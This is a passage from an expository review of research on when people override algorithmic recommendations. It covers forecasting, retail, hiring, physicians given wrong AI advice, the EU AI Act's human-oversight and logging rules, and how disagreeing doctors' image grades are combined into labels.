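In most hospitals and courts, the person decides when to rely on the software, and this often works badly. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles, only 16 of which found that people with an algorithm's help outperformed both the algorithm and unaided people. They tried to improve on this in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure, outperforming both unaided participants and any of the algorithms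 alone.

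## Managers who adjust forecasts and hiring recommendations

Sales forecasts are easier to check than bail decisions. A company can record the software's forecast and its staff's final forecast, then compare both with actual sales. The comparison is imperfect because when a product sells out, nobody knows how much more customers would have bought.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, used such records to study judgmental adjustment, the practice of changing a statistical forecast by hand. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers, which made drugs, food and household products. Their earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes how the companies made their forecasts. Software projected each product's past sales forward, and then people from forecasting,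 marketing, production and sales met to review the results. They brought information the software lacked, such as a planned promotion. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer changed 14% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 8% in another.

On average, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and they were more often in the wrong direction.

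A planner who adds 40% to a forecast probably has a particular event in mind, but one who adds 3% may be reacting to random changes in recent sales. The working paper cites laboratory evidence that forecasters see patterns in noise. In one experiment, they kept making adjustments even though a display showed that the adjustments were costing them money.

An adjustment can also go in the right direction and still make the forecast worse. If the software forecasts *f* and the planner changes this to *g*, the new forecast is better only if sales end up on *g*'s side of the midpoint, (*f* + *g*)/2. Suppose a planner hears about a promotion and raises a forecast from 100 crates to 140, and the company sells 115. She was right that the software's forecast was too low, but her change increased the error from 15 crates to 25.

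Fildes and colleagues blame a general bias towards optimism for the poor record of upward adjustments. Office politics may add to the bias. In an earlier study of product managers at a multinational, 92% thought politics influenced their forecasts. Fildes and colleagues built statistical models to remove the bias. For example, if a company's upward adjustments are typically twice as large as they should be, it can halve each one and still use most of what the planners know.

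### Merchants who overruled a stocking tool

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it leads to better decisions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured profit directly at a car-parts retailer. Software flagged products to remove from particular stores, and merchants could keep them on the shelf. The experiment covered about 4,400 products and 2,800 stores. For each product, the company followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchant in the rest, so the researchers could compare the two decisions for the same part.

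The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Software that relies on past sales probably has the least data when a part is only starting to sell, and a merchant may know why demand is about to rise. A retailer can usually tell beforehand which products are growing, so it could allow overrides for those and follow the software for the others.

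In a later experiment at a car-parts chain, merchants could change the sales forecast that went into the inventory algorithm, rather than overrule the final stocking decision. According to Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, this raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The benefit varied with a product's profit margin, the stage in its life cycle and the size of its supplier.

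The two retail experiments suggest that people should adjust an algorithm's inputs and leave its outputs alone, but they don't isolate the effect of where the merchant intervenes, because one was about dropping a product and the other about how much to stock. The surgeons' risk estimates also support adjusting inputs, since they improved a model when researchers added them as one more factor.

Kesavan and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily increase profits. Suppose a store stocks exactly as many parts as it forecasts, earns $40 on each sale and pays $2 to hold each unsold part. The software forecasts 10 sales, the merchant raises this to 14, and 11 customers come. The merchant's forecast is off by three parts and the software's by one, so her adjustment would count as a mistake if judged on accuracy alone. But it earns the store $34 more, because the extra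 sale brings in $40 and the three leftover parts cost $6.

### Averaging with the algorithm

A manager who sees an algorithm's forecast doesn't have to accept or reject it, and can settle on a number in between. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to do this in a particular way, which they call naive advice weighting. The final forecast is

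*w* × (own forecast) + (1 − *w*) × (algorithm's forecast),

and the weight *w* stays the same whether or not the person knows something that the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose the algorithm always forecasts 100 meals for a restaurant. On an ordinary day, demand is 100 and the manager guesses 110. On a festival day, when the algorithm has no data on the festival, demand is 160 and she guesses 160. The table shows her results over nine ordinary days and one festival.

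| Method | Ordinary day | Festival day | Total error over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Manager alone | 110 | 160 | 90 |
| Half weight on each | 105 | 130 | 75 |
| Algorithm on ordinary days, manager on the festival | 100 | 160 | 0 |

When she gives her own guess half the weight, she moves too far from the algorithm on ordinary days and not far enough for the festival. Her total error is larger than if she had copied the algorithm every day. With these numbers, the best constant weight on her own guess is zero, which ignores what she knows about the festival.

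In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Their bias towards constant weights increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants learned which facts the algorithm used, though not how it combined them. This reduced error by 25%, because they could better judge when to depart from the algorithm. A third experiment was designed to stop participants from averaging and have them adjust the algorithm's predictions only for their private information, and error fell by 34%.

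Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose a similar remedy in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. Companies usually ask an expert for her own forecast and feed it into the algorithm. They suggest asking her instead how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information it doesn't use. The restaurant manager would answer "nothing" on an ordinary day and "add 60" for the festival.

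They prove that the second question leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. To give a full forecast, the manager has to work out what an ordinary Tuesday looks like, which adds noise to something the algorithm already handles well. She skips that step if she names only the adjustment. But she still has to recognise what counts as private information, and she may find it hard to tell a hunch about Tuesdays from knowledge of a festival.

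People may also give their own forecasts too much weight because they are overconfident. In fact-checking experiments, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people under-used AI predictions more because they were overconfident about their own information than because they doubted the AI. The best policy in that study was to automate the cases where the AI's predictions were high-confidence and give people the uncertain cases along with the AI's predictions. Showing people those predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the other cases.

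### Hiring managers who made exceptions

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied overrides at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, such as call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. These jobs have high turnover, so the researchers judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed.

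After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 15% longer. The researchers counted exceptions, cases in which a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one was available. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies, because a manager whose applicants are all rated green cannot make any.

Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had mostly been acting on useful private information, such as an impressive interview, more exceptions should have meant longer stays. Some of the exceptions may still have been good, since the result is about the managers' overall habit of overruling the test.

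Hiring has a selective labels problem, since nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But some applicants whom a manager had passed over later got a job at the same firm, and they tended to stay longer than the lower-rated people the manager had chosen instead. This is useful evidence, though the passed-over applicants who were still available later may not be typical of everyone the managers rejected.

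A manager might also accept shorter stays in exchange for better work. Hoffman and colleagues checked this for the workers whose output was recorded and found no sign of it. A manager could still have valued something that neither length of stay nor output captures, such as how a person treats colleagues.

A high override rate was a warning sign about managers in these firms, but not about the bail judges or the Boston doctors who received kidney alerts. Before relying on override counts, an organisation therefore has to check them against outcomes.

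### Overriding to look skilled

All the explanations so far assume the person is trying to get the answer right. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who deliberately override good advice because following it makes them look replaceable.

In the model, a worker forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. He has a private hunch, and both he and his boss see the algorithm's forecast. A skilled worker's hunches are right more often than the algorithm is, and an unskilled worker's are right less often. Only the worker knows whether he is skilled, and he wants his boss to think he is. The firm would do best if skilled workers followed their hunches and unskilled ones followed the algorithm.

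Skilled workers can't remain the only ones who override the algorithm, because any override would then prove that a worker was skilled, and unskilled workers would start overriding too. The more they do so, the less an override impresses the boss, and a wrong override looks especially bad. In the model's equilibrium, an unskilled worker gains as much from overriding the algorithm as from following it, so he does each some of the time.

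Suppose skilled workers' hunches are right 90% of the time, unskilled workers' 60%, and the algorithm's forecasts 80%. In the model's solution for these numbers, an unskilled worker overrides the algorithm about 55% of the time when his hunch differs from its forecast. The table covers 1,000 decisions, half by each kind of worker.

| Worker | Overrides | Algorithm was wrong | Algorithm was right |
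|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 130 | 90 | 40 |
| Unskilled | 122 | 33 | 89 |
| Both | 252 | 123 | 129 |

If only the skilled workers overrode the algorithm, accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%. When unskilled workers override it too, accuracy falls to just over 79%. The overrides are still informative, since 49% of the overridden forecasts were wrong, compared with 20% of all the algorithm's forecasts. But the boss can't tell from a single override whether the worker had a good hunch or wanted to seem to have one.

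A less accurate algorithm makes the problem worse by giving unskilled workers more reason to override it just to look skilled. They lose less by overriding it because it is wrong more often. Skilled workers also disagree with it more often, so an override makes a worker look more skilled.

This result depends on the boss being able to compare the worker's forecast with the algorithm's. Weitzner shows that in the version without an algorithm, workers can report their hunches honestly because the boss judges them only on accuracy. The same reasoning suggests a remedy, which is to show the boss only the worker's final forecast and the outcome. An unskilled worker would then do best to copy the algorithm, but the firm would have no record of overrides to learn from.

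Weitzner cites research in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations, and a finding that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm. Both are consistent with the model but don't test it, and he accepts that psychology may explain part of the pattern. Judges may also face pressure to follow the algorithm. Albright argues that in Kentucky, following a recommendation lets a judge share the blame if a release goes wrong. Whether reputation encourages or discourages overrides presumably depends on what the person's superiors or voters hold against them. Either way, the override log partly reflects the person's incentives, and a program trained on it would learn those too.

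### The right to adjust

If an organisation responds to bad overrides by banning overrides, people may refuse to use the algorithm. In the student-forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, far more participants chose the model when they could alter its forecasts than when they couldn't. The researchers ran three more studies online to see how general this effect was and what drawbacks it had.

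In the second, 1,040 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers and could use a model that missed by 4.3 places on average. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. This rose to 75% among those who could move each forecast by up to five places, and to 77% among those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. But people in the last group were no more accurate overall than those who couldn't change anything. Some of those who used the model replaced its forecasts with much worse ones, and those who chose not to use it did particularly badly.

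The third study, with 816 people, again used the students' test scores and varied how far participants could move each forecast. When they could move it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose the model, compared with 47% when they couldn't move it at all. Among the three groups that could adjust forecasts, the size of the limit had no detectable effect on that choice. Even those limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by an average of 1.33.

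The fourth study looked at what happened after people had seen the model make mistakes. In a first round of ten forecasts, some of the 818 participants had to use the model unaltered, some could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and others could use it as freely as they liked. Those who had to use it unaltered were less satisfied. They also lost more confidence in the process after seeing the results, although they had done slightly better than the others. Everyone then chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it.

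Freedom to adjust made forecasts worse. In the first round, people who could use the model freely made larger errors than those who had to follow it. In the second round, people who chose limited adjustments missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as the 18.2 for those who chose the model alone. Those who chose to use the model freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. Because participants picked their own method in that round, some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

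Letting people adjust a model's predictions can lower a company's average error, even if the adjustments lose some accuracy, when enough people stop ignoring the model. Suppose the model misses by 18 points and unaided people miss by 24. If 47% use the model unaltered and the rest ignore it, the average error is 21.2. If permission to adjust raises the share using the model to 70% but increases their error to 19, the average falls to 20.5. This argument is much weaker where a company can require staff to use the model, though it may still want to allow adjustments so that staff are less dissatisfied.

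Dietvorst and colleagues favour capping the size of each adjustment, but their participants had no information that the model lacked. In the companies that Fildes and colleagues studied, large adjustments were useful and small ones often did harm. A cap would block the large adjustments and allow the small ones. With a limit of 10 meals, the restaurant manager could raise her festival forecast only to 110 when demand was going to be 160. Dietvorst and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that experts with important private information might instead get a few changes of any size. That rule failed to improve accuracy in the airline study, so its success depends on people saving their changes for cases where they know something the model doesn't.

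Later studies support the basic effect but differ on which kind of control matters. *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2022) replicated the finding that people use an algorithm more if they can slightly change its output. Letting them influence its inputs did little. But *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi), a field experiment at a vending-machine business, found that workers were generally reluctant to follow advice on which drinks to stock but became more willing once the algorithm used their forecasts. The results may differ because those workers knew their machines, while people in a laboratory have no comparable knowledge to contribute.

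Letting people adjust an algorithm's advice also can't remove every reason they ignore it. Lee and Sinchaisri's *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* examined responses from a game in which players ran a virtual kitchen after losing their chef. An algorithm's tip was to have the server, a slow cook, make two of the four burgers. Between 24% and 48% of players followed this tip, while 83% to 88% followed a more intuitive but less effective one suggested by earlier players. Some players distrusted the algorithm's tip. Others tried to follow it but couldn't fit it into their plan, lost count of the burgers, or worried that experimenting would cost them their bonus.

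## The EU's human-oversight rule and physicians given wrong AI advice

Companies can decide whether staff may overrule an algorithm, but the European Union will soon require that someone be able to do so in uses of AI it classes as high-risk. The rule is based on the assumption that people who can reject a wrong output will usually recognise one. Several experiments have tested this assumption on physicians.

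According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU's AI Act classes two kinds of system as high-risk. They are stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the oversight rule for both. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to stop the system and "to otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output".

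Most of these duties concern what overseers are able to do. Article 14 requires people to approve each output only in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. In those cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police and border control.

These rules do not apply yet. For stand-alone systems, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

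### Whether the logs must include overrides

High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, these logs are meant to help identify situations where the system may have become dangerous, support monitoring after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. An override could easily be relevant to all three purposes, so a cautious provider might record it, but the text doesn't expressly require this, and it doesn't require the overseer's reasons.

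Biometric identification is again the exception, because the log must record who verified a match, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*. For high-risk systems in general, the organisation using the system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide by the company BAUER GROUP.

A hospital could keep a complete record of what its AI recommended but no record of what the physicians did about it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough to comply with the Act when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from how people divide the work and exercise oversight.

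### Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world, including some on the Allegheny screening tool. He argues that they share two flaws. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, if overseers can't catch errors, an oversight rule makes a bad algorithm look acceptable without making it safer.

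An oversight rule could help a welfare agency justify buying an algorithm that often misjudges who qualifies for benefits. The agency would otherwise have to defend the algorithm's accuracy, but under the rule it can answer that a caseworker checks every decision. If the caseworker can't tell which decisions are wrong, claimants suffer the same errors and she gets the blame.

Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits a given decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

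He was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, but most of his argument applies to the final text. Article 14 does warn about automation bias. It also presents oversight as protection against risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't formally offer oversight in place of an accurate system. But the article doesn't expressly require anyone to show that overseers catch errors, though a strict regulator might read that requirement into the word "effectively".

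The best reply to Green is that people's ability to catch errors depends on their working conditions, which a law can improve. Allegheny's screeners made up for a faulty score because they could open the family's records. McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment suggests that better-designed recommendations can help people outperform an algorithm. Warnings may help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which 175 students played clinicians, and those warned about the AI's errors picked up less of its bias.

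Anyone who gives this reply accepts that oversight works only under some conditions, which is why Green wants evidence first. The two sides still disagree about the default when nobody has that evidence. Supporters of oversight rules can say that even a poor overseer catches a few errors. Green answers that the rules let agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to reject. Experiments on individual decisions can show how many errors overseers catch, but they can't settle whether the rules lead agencies to adopt such algorithms.

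### Chest X-rays with wrong advice

In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with what they believed was an AI assistant. Most were still in training, and 132 were radiologists. They looked at each X-ray first, then saw a suggested diagnosis that they could accept, change or reject. Experts had actually prepared the suggestions, making six of the eight right and two wrong, with the wrong ones distributed at random. Some physicians also saw boxes around the suspicious areas, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

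When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they diagnosed 23.6% and 26.1% correctly.

| Explanation | Wrong advice, correct diagnosis | Right advice, wrong diagnosis | Accuracy of the advice | Accuracy of the physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 45 of 191 | 42 of 583 | 75.3% | 75.7% |
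| Comparison image | 62 of 238 | 106 of 723 | 75.2% | 70.7% |

Physicians shown comparison images would have done better by always following the AI, and those shown boxes did about as well as the AI alone. The physicians' disagreements with the AI were still informative, because at least 42% of the suggestions they disagreed with were wrong, compared with 25% of all suggestions.

Every physician received advice, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Some errors were much easier to catch than others. When the AI mistook pneumonia for congestion, 24 of 45 physicians still gave the right diagnosis. When it missed a broken rib, only 8 of 58 were right, but nearly half of those given correct advice on that case also got it wrong.

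Physicians accepted the AI's diagnosis faster when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong, but they didn't rate that advice as clearly more useful. An explanation can therefore make people more willing to follow advice without helping them judge it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

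### Evidence that contradicts the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would stop trusting a wrong AI if they saw the result of every decision. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and could give each one a new drug or withhold it. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong because the drug was equally effective, or equally ineffective, in both groups. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, and at the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

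| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

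On average, the physicians kept treating the two groups differently and believed that the drug worked better in the first group. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug had a substantial effect.

Because the physicians followed the labels, they saw less evidence against them. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates would differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance alone. A physician who initially trusted the AI may have seen little reason to change her mind.

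Luck is unlikely to explain the results of the second experiment, where the average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and both groups had the same underlying recovery rate. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients, so many physicians may have paid little attention to the untreated ones.

Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI could have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. In practice, they would also have medical histories and experience to draw on. The researchers also recruited participants through an online survey platform and took their word that they were doctors. Still, the physicians gave their ratings after 60 results, and by then they had enough information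 to doubt the drug.

### How radiologists combine an AI's prediction with their own

Physicians can also give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the image and sometimes also saw the AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the image. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, which is a demanding standard but not proof of what was wrong with the patient.

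The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't significantly improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident.

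More information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own, even though both were based partly on the same image.

Suppose a patient has a 25% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 3, and the X-ray shows a shadow that is three times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. The radiologist multiplies the odds by three and gets 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI also reports 50%, based on the same shadow. If it detected nothing else, she should stay at 50%. If she counts the shadow again as new evidence, she multiplies by three a second time and reaches 75%. In a simple model of underweighting, she multiplies by 3^*b* instead, with *b* below 1. If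 *b* is one-half, she reaches 63%. She has given the AI's opinion less weight than independent evidence would deserve, but her estimate is still too high because the opinion added no new evidence.

This helps explain how people can underuse an AI in general and still follow it when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. An overseer under Article 14 would normally see the output she is supposed to check.

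### What a missing override shows

If physicians often accept wrong advice, an accepted recommendation is weak evidence that the advice was right. Suppose a share *e* of an AI's outputs is wrong, and overseers accept a share *m* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones. The chance that an accepted output is wrong is then

*em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

In the 2022 X-ray experiment, 25% of the advice was wrong. Physicians made the right diagnosis in about 25% of the cases with wrong advice and 89% of the cases with right advice. If we assume that they accepted wrong advice whenever they failed to correct it, they accepted 75% of the wrong advice (*m* = 0.75) and 89% of the right advice (*f* = 0.89), so about 22% of the accepted advice was wrong. Learning that a physician accepted a suggestion would therefore lower the chance that it was wrong only from 25% to 22%. If the physician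 accepted just one in ten wrong suggestions and the same share of right ones as before, the chance would fall to about 4%.

A hospital can't determine *m* from the log alone, because a wrong suggestion that nobody questioned looks the same there as a right one. It could estimate *m* by mixing in test cases with known answers. It could also have physicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which would show when the advice changed their minds. Article 14 doesn't expressly require either method.

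### Evidence from other fields

Wider reviews also find that adding a person to a good algorithm often makes it less accurate. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed people. Similarly, the review that McLaughlin and Spiess cite found that people with an algorithm's help seldom performed best.

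Averages like these don't show which errors people catch. Sele and Chugunova studied people who monitored an algorithm's recommendations and could adjust them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that these monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If this pattern is common, human oversight is weakest for the recommendations that most need correcting.

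Most trials also provide little evidence about what happens after months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the tool. An overseer might learn when to distrust it, or she might gradually stop checking it. She might also lose the skill to work without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and withdrawing the assistance at different times for different people, so that researchers can measure these changes separately.

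In a field experiment in college admissions, the experts were much harder to sway. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the applicant's chance of admission based on past decisions. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different historical data, and the models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

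Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when the officer saw the higher of their two scores, even when the models disagreed widely. An arbitrary choice between two models therefore had little effect on who got in. Officers could also consider essays, recommendation letters and the university's priorities, which the models did not use. They used the score mainly to decide which applications to read first or look at again, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

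The officers could have got this result by ignoring the scores altogether, so it doesn't show that they recognised bad ones. If they did ignore the scores, good ones wouldn't have helped them either. The experiment measures the officers' independence but not their accuracy, because there is no correct answer to who deserves a place.

### Public trust

Human oversight may matter to the public even if it catches few errors. Green cites research in which people saw algorithms' decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanizing to be evaluated by an algorithm. Knowing that a person can overrule the algorithm may ease some of that discomfort, much as being able to adjust a model's forecasts makes people more willing to use it.

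Green's worry about a false sense of security applies here too. A patient who accepts AI because a doctor can overrule it is presumably counting on the doctor to notice when the AI is wrong. A hospital could earn that trust by measuring how often its doctors notice the AI's errors and publishing the result.

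## Doctors who grade the same medical image differently

A hospital can't count an AI's mistakes without knowing the right answers. For medical images, those answers usually come from doctors, who often disagree. In the chest X-ray studies, researchers treated a panel's majority vote or average opinion as the truth. How researchers combine the opinions affects both what a program learns and how accurate it appears.

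Photographs of the retina are a well-studied example. Diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, which can cause blindness. Doctors grade the damage as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and clinics commonly refer patients graded moderate or worse to a specialist. The grade can depend on a single red dot. If the dot is a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a vessel wall) and nothing else is wrong, the grade is mild, but if it is a haemorrhage, the grade is moderate.

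*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which the kappa between graders ranged from 0.40 to 0.65. In the data used to train a grading program in *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), two experts agreed 55.4% of the time. An expert who graded the same image twice gave the same grade only 70.7% of the time, and this inconsistency is noise because the image hadn't changed. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates this situational noise from the difficulty of the item and from an annotator's stable habits. Repeat gradings are the most direct way to measure situational noise, but most datasets have few of them.

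### Majority vote and discussion

The simplest way to get a single label is to take the majority vote of three or more graders. In adjudication, which is slower, either a senior doctor settles each disagreement or the graders discuss it until they all agree.

Krause and colleagues compared majority vote with discussion as ways to grade 1,813 photographs. Three retina specialists graded each one independently, then discussed those they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The consensus differed from the majority vote on 113 photographs and was more severe on 97 of them. It graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse. The majority vote had graded 25 of these below moderate, including 22 as free of disease. Individually, the specialists had missed between 18% and 26% of the 210.

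A majority vote works badly for signs that are easy to overlook. Suppose each of three specialists has a 40% chance of noticing a faint sign, independently of the others. Two or more will notice it only 35% of the time, so the vote does worse than one specialist alone. But at least one will notice it 78% of the time and can point it out to the others if they discuss the image.

Three ophthalmologists from outside the specialist panel graded the same photographs. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them, and a retina specialist reviewed each one to find the likely reason.

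| Likely reason | Photographs | Majority too mild | Majority too severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Dust or another artifact confused with disease | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Microaneurysm confused with haemorrhage | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the damage | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Other | 29 | 20 | 9 |

Most of these look like ordinary mistakes, but the consensus can also be wrong. The specialists discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so any mistake all three made stayed in the labels.

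Some of the specialists' disagreements were also about definitions. They found the official descriptions ambiguous. For example, a photograph with many haemorrhages could count as moderate or severe. Agreeing on more precise definitions resolved many of the disputes. The specialists had also used different rules for macular edema, a swelling near the centre of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The study's protocol set the limit at one for these photographs and two for another set. For a specialist who used the wider limit, the discussion replaced one rule with another rather than correcting a misreading.

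Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, so the team adjudicated only 0.22% of the photographs it used to develop its program. It trained the program on the other 1.67 million or so and used the adjudicated ones to choose between versions.

The team scored the program by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen photograph with disease above one without. For moderate or worse disease, the score against the specialists' consensus rose from 0.942 for an earlier program to 0.986 for the new one. The new program also had sharper images, more training data and a newer design, so the labels can't be credited with the whole gain.

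The labels' effect is clearer in a test where the team varied only the sharpness of the images. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the program's score from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was scored against the consensus, but by only about 1% when it was scored against the majority vote. In the least sharp images, a microaneurysm could occupy less than one pixel. A program that starts to detect microaneurysms in sharper images is counted wrong wherever the majority overlooked them, which would explain why most of the improvement didn't show up against the majority vote.

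### Estimating how reliable each grader is

A majority vote also gives every grader the same weight, although some are better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each grader's error rates without knowing the right answers. In their example, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) reuses this example. Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980), in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, took a similar approach with ten anaesthetists and 200 patients.

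The method starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each grader's error rates. It then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Use the error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each image.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate each grader's error rates.

For the first step, let π(*k*) be the share of images whose true grade is *k*, and let φⱼ(*g* | *k*) be the chance that grader *j* answers *g* when the truth is *k*. If the graders answer *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃, the probability that the true grade is *k* is proportional to

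π(*k*) × φ₁(*g*₁ | *k*) × φ₂(*g*₂ | *k*) × φ₃(*g*₃ | *k*).

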